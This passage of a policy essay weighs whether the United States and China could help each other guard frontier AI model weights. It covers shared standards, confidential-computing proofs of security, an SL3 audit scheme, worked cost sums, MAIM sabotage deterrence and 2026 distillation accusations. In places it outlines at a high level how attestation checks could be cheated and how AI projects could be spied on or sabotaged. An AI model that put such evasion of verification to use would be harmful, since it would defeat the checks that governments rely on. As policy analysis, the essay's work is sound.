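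|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Nothing beyond a text that anyone can read. | Nothing, unless the recipient says whether it follows the standard. | A little at SL3 and a lot at SL5, if the recipient follows it. |
| Shared terms and training | A little, through examples and answers. | A little, through the trainees' questions. | Somewhat, because trained staff notice more intruders. |
| Reports on criminal groups | Possibly a source, or a break-in at one of its own laboratories. | Very little, unless the recipient reports back. | Hardly at all, unless the recipient searches its network and finds them. |
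| Fixes for common software | That it knew of the flaw. | Nothing. | It closes one way in. |
| Jointly designed open hardware | Some of what its engineers know about attacks and defences. | The same about the rival's engineers. | Possibly a lot, because a good device also hinders states. |
| Security testing of the rival's laboratory | Its testers' methods and tools. | A map of the laboratory's weaknesses. | It closes the gaps that the testers report, but may show them others. |
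| On-site inspection | What its inspectors look for. | The laboratory's layout, equipment and routines. | Little directly, and what the inspectors see may help the spies. |

Help that reveals little can still shut out the giver's spies. A rival would learn no more from a published SL5 standard than any other reader, but a rival that met the standard could keep out even top-priority operations. The giver can therefore avoid the exposure that worried the nuclear laboratories by choosing the right form of help, but that choice doesn't solve the problem in step 3 of the argument against cooperation.

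### Standards, training and warnings

RAND published its description of SL3 in 2024, so an American official who gave a copy to a Chinese laboratory would reveal nothing new. A new standard might show what its writers fear, but they can decide what to leave out before they publish it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on outcomes than on actions. For example, a rule that no single employee can copy the weights lets each laboratory choose its own method and keep it secret.

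Training reveals more because the participants talk to each other. An engineer who asks how to cancel a stolen password on ten thousand machines at once hints that their own laboratory cannot do it. The trainer may also reveal something, since the most useful examples come from experience. Both sides can reduce the risk by discussing an invented laboratory and agreeing on the topics beforehand, as American officials did for the nuclear workshops in Beijing. A shared glossary carries almost no risk and makes misunderstandings less likely in later conversations.

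A report on a criminal group can leave out how the sender learned of it, as warnings about terrorist plots do. A laboratory that the group has attacked could also describe the thieves' method, though this would tell the rival what had worked there. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what information to share and with whom. *AI Security Priorities* ranks sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, but it discusses sharing among laboratories, industry and government, not with a rival state.

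Someone can share a software fix without knowing who was vulnerable. But an expert can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Criminals can do this too, so a laboratory that installs the fix late may be in more danger than it was before the fix was released.

### Hardware, break-in tests and inspections

American and Chinese engineers could jointly design a device that limits outgoing data, or a tamper-resistant module to hold the weights, which *AI Security Priorities* ranks eighth in importance. They would publish the design, and each country would build its own copy. But engineers cannot design a defence together without discussing the attacks they expect. They might also have to explain how their AI chips work. Bucknall and colleagues raise this concern about hardware for checking compliance with agreements, and note that some designs avoid it by working independently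 of the chips. A limiter on the outgoing cable, for example, only has to count bytes.

One partner might plant a hidden flaw in a tool's design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. That makes sabotage riskier, but the flaw might still go unnoticed.

A security test reveals far more. The testers try to break in as thieves would, then list every route that worked, which is a list a spy would want. Even if the laboratory closes every gap on it, the testers still know how the network is laid out and which employees open strange attachments. They could also leave a gap out of the report and tell their own country's spies about it. The laboratory can also record the attack and study the testers' tools.

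A government could avoid most of this by sharing instructions for the test and letting the rival's own experts run it. *AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for top-tier tests of this kind second in cost-effectiveness. Irregular, which sells such tests, helped write the agenda, but independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias.

An inspector who comes to count the computers in a data centre could also learn what security systems it uses and where its hardware is vulnerable, Bucknall and colleagues warn. Arms control treaties have dealt with similar problems by limiting what inspectors could see. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads. Inspectors could then count the warheads without seeing their technical characteristics, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification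 and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The Open Skies Treaty let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the state being observed could check the aircraft before it took off.

Covers are harder to use in a security inspection. A missile's owner could cover the warheads to hide their design because the inspectors only wanted to count them. Inspectors checking whether a laboratory is secure have to look at its defences, which are what the laboratory most wants to hide from them.

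### What researchers think rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint research on AI safety could harm a state that works with a rival. The research might make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let the rival do damage, for example by planting a backdoor. They judge verification methods and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure or methods of testing models. Joint tests may require privileged access to a model, and a technique that draws out a model's best performance in a test can also make it more useful to its owner.

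Rivals could work together on protocols for securing model weights while revealing little to each other. They could jointly study cryptographic methods for protecting large models, agree on how protective hardware should connect to other equipment, and develop ways for a third party to check a laboratory's security without access to its weights. Each developer would keep its own security measures confidential. The paper cites international cryptographic standards as a precedent. AES supports that comparison, but the history of Dual_EC_DRBG makes it less reassuring.

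The four dangers do not include the helper losing its own ability to spy on the rival. An official who concluded from the paper that weight security was a fairly safe subject could therefore still meet strong resistance from an intelligence agency. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgement. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, so they may misjudge what a Chinese laboratory would consider sensitive.

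Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss in unofficial talks without spreading know-how for dangerous AI or accidentally revealing how advanced either country's AI was. They considered it fairly safe to share lessons about developers' best practices, as long as nobody discussed unpublished technical details. Some of these practices, such as "security standards" and "protection against espionage", would themselves slow the spread of dangerous AI. Each side would then be advising the other on how to keep out spies, presumably including the adviser's own. Guest and Williams do not discuss that conflict, and they leave aside the risk that people who attend such talks become easier targets for espionage.

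Some people inside the companies now support the idea that rivals can share some safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. It describes research on managing AI's risks as often being a mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". That exception covers the weights, but not necessarily advice on guarding them. The document does not independently confirm Bucknall and colleagues' view, because it cites their paper and at least five people worked on both.

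### Whether a yes-or-no answer can prove security

The third-party checks that Bucknall and colleagues suggest would keep the weights secret, but the third party might still learn how the laboratory protects them. A laboratory would prefer to prove that it meets a security level without showing how. Information barriers did something similar for plutonium by displaying only "yes" or "no".

Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, is the nearest equivalent for AI. It runs a program in a protected area where even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what happens. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies it to tests of a model's behaviour. The developer loads the model into the protected area and the auditor loads the test. The protected area then publishes the score, along with short codes that identify the exact weights and program. The auditor never sees the weights, and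 the developer never sees the test questions. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that makes privacy software.

A laboratory could try to prove part of its security in a similar way:

1. Both governments read a short program that checks, for example, whether the weights sit on dedicated machines and whether copying them takes two people's approval.
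2. Each machine in the laboratory signs a statement of its own settings with a secret key inside its hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this hardware attestation.
3. The laboratory feeds the signed statements to the program in the protected area of a chip.
4. The chip signs a "yes" or a "no", together with a code that identifies the program.
5. The rival checks the signature and the code. It learns that the agreed program gave this answer, but does not see the settings.

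This could work for software versions, access rules and limits on outgoing data. But SL3 also covers buildings and staff, which a chip cannot check, so someone has to inspect them in person.

The laboratory could also cheat by connecting the program to a few well-protected machines while keeping a second copy of the weights elsewhere. The check was easier with an information barrier because the container stood in front of the detector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that anyone testing a rival's model similarly has to make sure it is the right one. The paper also warns that current AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. A state that extracted the secret key from a chip could sign any answer it liked.

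Each side would also have to trust the chip's maker. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced forms of confidential computing, but Beijing would be reluctant to rely on a signature from an Nvidia chip, as Washington would be with one from a Huawei chip.

A laboratory's security can also fail the day after it passes a check, because someone discovers a new software flaw or a manager gives the wrong person access, whereas a lump of plutonium that passes a test today will still pass it next year. A proof of security would therefore have to be repeated often to be useful, and each repetition would reveal a little more to the rival.

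The yes-or-no principle therefore suits narrow facts about machines better than the security of a whole laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one such check for secret training. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be doing work its owner has not declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

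### An SL3 checklist with domestic auditors

The United States and China could avoid most of these technical problems by asking each other for less proof. A modest agreement might work like this:

1. The two governments publish a checklist based on RAND's SL3, with a test for each item. To check that no single employee can copy the weights, for example, an auditor would try to do it from one employee's account.
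2. Each government approves auditors from its own country and gives them the legal power to enter laboratories.
3. The auditors examine every laboratory whose models pass an agreed threshold, and try to break in as a criminal group would. A laboratory that fails has 90 days to fix the problems.
4. The auditors give the details only to the laboratory and their own government.
5. On a fixed date each year, each government tells the other whether all its laboratories meet the checklist. The statement names no laboratory and describes no defences.

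Neither government would reveal or learn much, and their spies would lose only their easy operations. Since RAND's levels are already public, most of the benefit would come from the audits and the deadline. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminals and insiders, but others had made no public commitment when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published.

Governments already use a similar arrangement for encryption. NIST has approved laboratories in 29 countries to check that products use AES correctly, so a customer can rely on a certificate without reading the product's code.

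In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examine how such audits could work in the United States by studying seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect rules backed by law to achieve the most security and to cost companies the most. An industry group that certified its own members would be cheaper, but it would probably set weaker rules and cover fewer companies. An agreement that covered every frontier laboratory would therefore need rules backed by law. Because the study covers only American systems, it provides little evidence about how independent a Chinese auditor could be.

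Two of the schemes that Mitch and colleagues outline would publicly name companies that break the rules. This would pressure the companies, but it would also show foreign spies which laboratories to attack. The bare yes-or-no statement names no one, though a "no" would still be useful to a spy.

Suppose a country has six frontier laboratories, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing the audit. If the government reported on each one separately, a foreign agency would know which had failed. If it gave only a single answer on whether all six had passed, that answer would be "no" about 47 per cent of the time. After a "no", the agency would put each laboratory's chance of having failed at about 21 per cent, up from 10. The 90 days for repairs would help more, because if laboratories fixed four failures out of five in that time, the government could honestly answer "yes" about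 89 per cent of the time.

For the same reason, the governments should ask for a single answer covering the whole checklist. Separate answers for 30 items would show a spy which protections were missing. The governments should also ask only whether laboratories meet at least SL3, because an answer about SL4 would show whether a more ambitious operation was likely to succeed.

The auditors would become targets, since their files would describe the weaknesses of every frontier lab in the country. They would have to guard those files about as well as the labs guard their weights, or the agreement could make theft easier.

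### Why a rival might believe the statement

A sceptic in Washington would object that China's auditors answer to the Chinese government, which could order them to pass a laboratory that had failed, and a sceptic in Beijing could say the same about American auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats independence as a core principle of any audit. However, a domestic auditor may be independent of the company but not of the state, and neither government could check the results reported by the other's auditors.

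However, a government has little to gain from falsely claiming that its laboratories are secure, because criminals and foreign spies could still rob them. By contrast, a state that secretly keeps warheads it promised to destroy is stronger for the lie. A rival that believes the false security claim also loses little, since it has given away only a public checklist and its own laboratories needed to meet SL3 anyway. The main danger is that the rival might become less watchful for thefts from the lying government's laboratories.

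This reply is less convincing for companies. A laboratory that wanted to save time or money might deceive its auditors, because other people would suffer much of the harm from a stolen model. Its government would then pass on a false statement in good faith. Mitch and colleagues' strictest scheme includes inspections, break-in tests by the government and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would make such deception harder.

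The reply also fails if a state gains something by making the statement. Belfield proposes that states should be allowed to import advanced AI chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier AI. If a statement alone were enough to get the chips, China would have a strong reason to claim its laboratories were secure whether or not they were. The United States would then need outside inspectors, and China would have to show them its defences.

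Spies might discover that a statement about a laboratory's security is false, even without inspectors. American hackers who got into a Chinese laboratory with one stolen password would have good reason to doubt a statement that it met SL3. But if Washington challenged the statement, the laboratory might find out how the hackers got in, so they would probably prefer to say nothing.

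## Whether the leader or the laggard gains from mutual hardening

How much a state gives up by helping its rival guard model weights depends partly on which of them has the better models. The leader has little use for the laggard's weights, but the laggard may badly want the leader's. The leader should therefore be more willing to help, unless it worries about no longer being able to track the progress of a rival that might overtake it.

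### The leader's sum and the laggard's

Suppose that help with security lowers the chance of a non-state thief stealing the rival's weights by *a*, and that such a theft would do the helper harm *H*. The same help lowers the helper's own chance of copying the weights by *b*, and a copy would be worth *V* to it. If the helper also loses monitoring worth *M*, helping pays when:

*a × H > b × V + M*

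Defences that the rival would have installed anyway don't count.

The numbers in this example are invented. The security help cuts non-state thieves' chance of success by 3 percentage points and state spies' chance by 20. A theft by non-state thieves would do either country 100 units of harm.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from fewer non-state thefts | 3% × 100 = 3 | 3% × 100 = 3 |
| Value of a copy of the rival's weights | 2 | 40 |
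| Loss from a smaller chance of copying them | 20% × 2 = 0.4 | 20% × 40 = 8 |
| Result before any loss of monitoring | +2.6 | −5 |

On these numbers, the laggard would not help, as step 4 of the argument against cooperation predicts, but the leader would. Even the laggard would help if its spies' chance of success fell by less than 7.5 percentage points, because 7.5 per cent of 40 is 3. Security up to SL3 might meet that condition, since it would not stop a state's more ambitious operations, but SL5 almost certainly would not.

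Helping the rival improve its security leaves the leader worse off once the loss of monitoring, *M*, exceeds 2.6. If the rival's better security makes the leader 10 percentage points less likely to notice in time that it is about to be overtaken, and the leader would lose 30 from the surprise, then *M* is 3 and the leader is 0.4 worse off. A leader that is years ahead could ignore this risk, but probably not one that is only months ahead.

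The value of 2 may also be too low for the United States. An agency that copied an unreleased Chinese model could test the model's abilities directly, which is the best monitoring available. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding zero-days or recruiting agents, also have military or intelligence value, and he thinks neither country is likely to give them up. If a Chinese model were worth more than 15 to American agencies, the leader would refuse mutual hardening even if it lost no other monitoring.

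### What an exchange adds

In a mutual arrangement, each country's own laboratories also become harder to steal from. If a copied model harms its owner as much as it benefits the thief, and a non-state theft from either country harms both equally, the leader gains 2.6 from helping, 3 from keeping criminals and terrorists out of its own laboratories, and 8 from keeping out the laggard's spies, for a total of 13.6. The laggard loses 5 by helping and gains 3.4 from better security at home, for a net loss of 1.6. The leader gains enough to offer the laggard something more, such as the access to advanced chips that Belfield would tie to certified safety rules.

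But the leader can harden its own laboratories without the laggard's agreement. American companies can ask their own government for help, and China can't stop them. Once those companies have hardened their laboratories, Chinese spies lose their access. If Washington also helps Chinese laboratories harden, both sides gain in this example, provided that China trusts the help and Washington can accept seeing less of their work.

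### Hardening American laboratories to keep a lead

Most Americans who write about securing model weights focus on protecting American labs. In 2025, when experts estimated that China was only seven to ten months behind, The Cipher Brief called for intelligence agencies to give developers classified briefings on foreign operations against them. It also called for the president to put one federal agency in charge of supporting the industry's security. Such security protects the American lead by making China do its own research.

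It is uncertain how much of the leader's advantage mutual hardening would protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national effort to build the most powerful AI would require, calls Chinese laboratories "genuine contenders, even absent espionage". If that is right, shutting out Chinese spies would slow China down without removing it from the race, and China would lose less from being shut out than a country with no serious developers of its own.

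A laggard has a further reason to want the leader's security to stay weak. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, considers how China might react if the United States came close to building AI that could dominate everyone else. China might stay calm because it expected to catch up quickly, partly by stealing weights that the Americans had failed to secure. As long as it could do that, no large lead would open up and it would have no need to attack American data centres, but better security would take away that reassurance.

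### The case for letting rivals see in

Some strategists think the ability to see into and disrupt a rival's AI projects could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.
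2. Rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They could begin by covertly interfering with training and, if that failed, go on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.
3. A government that expected this would not try to win alone.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It depends on spying, because a state that can't see what its rival is building doesn't know when to act. They rank stealing weights only one rung above monitoring on their ladder of hostile acts.

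The same strategy calls for states to protect weights from terrorists and insiders, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider security that would stop a superpower implausible. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post announcing the paper, Hendrycks writes that RAND's security level SL5 would have benefits but is "remarkably daunting" and arguably much less important than SL3 or SL4. His comparison of AI to fissile material is about chips. He argues that powerful states should want each other to keep track of advanced chips, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its uranium and plutonium.

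This is close to the compromise of sharing security up to SL3 and no further, but SL4 fits it badly because two countries that both reached SL4 would lose much of the routine spying that is supposed to keep them calm. They would have to rely on their few top-priority operations.

Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to a race not to pursue SL5, so that rivals can see more and can stop a project with a cyberattack instead of a missile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would be left to deter them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

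If they are right, the leader's gain of 8 from keeping out the laggard's spies is misleading. Suppose that shutting the spies out completely made a war 1 percentage point more likely, and that the leader would lose 1,000 in that war. The leader would then gain 8 but lose an expected 10, so it would have a selfish reason to leave its laboratories somewhat open to its rival. That is nearly the opposite of The Cipher Brief's advice.

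### Whether spying would really keep the peace

The critics mostly doubt that spies could see enough or that saboteurs could do enough damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, makes both objections in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks's example of a line no state should cross is a large group of AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves. But laboratories approach that point gradually, and each improvement in a model's programming ability brings them closer. Foreign governments would need inspections to judge how close a laboratory was. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to secure inspections by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see.

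Sabotage might also only delay a developer, who could restart a corrupted training run from the last undamaged version of the model. Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) concentrates on what spies would look for. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but a rival may pull ahead with a better algorithm. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 surprised officials in Washington for roughly this reason. A spy who gets close enough to learn about an algorithm can also steal it, so monitoring meant to calm a rivalry may speed it up.

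Arnold also thinks American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. If so, equal security would reduce the two countries' chances of copying each other's models by different amounts. An agency with only a 10 per cent chance of copying a Chinese model cannot lose 20 points, so the 0.4 in the leader's sum would be at most 0.2. But American monitoring of Chinese laboratories is presumably weaker for the same reason, and Washington might be all the more anxious to keep what monitoring it has.

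In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined state, which would have to spend heavily on defences, and might lead it to choose less alarming methods. They also recommend against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

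Peter Wildeford doubts the theory in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that threats or acts of sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. He multiplies three guesses: 70 per cent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, 60 per cent that it would then act, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down. These are one researcher's opinions, but a government could act on the theory without being convinced of it. Suppose that no longer being able to watch a rival means a loss of 12 for the leader if the theory is true and no loss if it is false. A one-in-four chance that the theory is true then makes the expected loss 3, which is enough to turn the leader against helping.

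### What a stolen model is worth to China

The laggard refuses mainly because a stolen model is worth 40 in the example. The laggard would break even at 15, so the question is whether anything lowers the value that far.

Whether the leader or the laggard gains from mutual hardening may depend on how narrow the gap between the United States and China is. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner wrote in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that Chinese developers tended to match the best American systems "some number of months later". In mid-2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China that open-weight models, which include most of China's best, were a few months behind the closed frontier. In September, Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, which is longer than either estimate. None of these figures settles how wide the gap is between unreleased models, which a spy would most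 want.

If Chinese developers are eight months behind, a thief who needed 231 days to copy a model because of a transfer limit would finish only about 12 days before they matched it themselves. With a faster connection, the thief would gain most of the eight months. Hendrycks and Khoja think a small lead could grow very quickly if AI takes over AI research, so the gap could then matter much more.

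China's shortage of computing power makes stealing a finished model more attractive, because the thief avoids the cost of training one, but it also limits what China could do with the model afterwards. Delaney suggests that China might be unable to compete even with the same models as the United States. The shortage may not last. Brundage and Werner think that American chip controls only postpone China's progress, and that Beijing could build an enormous data centre much faster than the United States if it came to see AI as a matter of survival.

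Open-weight releases make theft less valuable and preventing it less useful, because a terrorist group that can download a model only a few months behind the best gains less by stealing the best one. If the extra harm from a theft were 40 instead of 100, helping would benefit either country by 1.2 instead of 3, and a much smaller loss of monitoring would deter the leader from helping. American help in securing a model that a Chinese laboratory is about to publish would prevent almost no harm. The fact that American spies would lose little is therefore a weaker reason for Washington to help than it first appears, except with models that China means to keep private.

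### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A laggard has less need to steal its rival's models if it can distil them by training its own models on their answers. American companies and officials made increasingly detailed accusations of distillation in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic said DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare notes that Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In April a White House memo accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns".

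On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly sent their requests by several routes and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they called this distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

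China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless and that Washington wanted to monopolize the AI industry. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. The state-owned newspaper Global Times, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, objected that the advisory offered no evidence and that the agencies themselves had acknowledged distillation as a legitimate research technique.

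The commerce ministry also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, so its reply did not amount to a denial that the six companies had done it. How much the six companies gained is harder to establish. Neither side has published a measurement, and American officials have an interest in crediting China's progress to American models, while Chinese officials have the opposite interest.

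Distillation is a limited substitute for stealing a model. It works only on models that customers can use, not on unreleased ones. Bessent said on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. That is a boast, but it's plausible that a company that mainly imitates another's answers will stay behind it, whereas a stolen model might let China start from the same point as the developer.

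Even so, a partial substitute could change the laggard's decision. If distillation supplied half of what a stolen model would, the stolen model's value would fall from 40 to 20. If scarce computing power cut that by a third, it would fall to about 13. Helping would then lose the laggard about 2.7 in chances to copy but gain it 3, leaving it slightly ahead before counting any lost monitoring.

American companies are trying to close off this substitute. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The government's plan is unlikely to frighten Chinese laboratories, according to Lawfare. If the plan works, stealing a model file will become more valuable to China, and Beijing will have less reason to help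 anyone secure such files.
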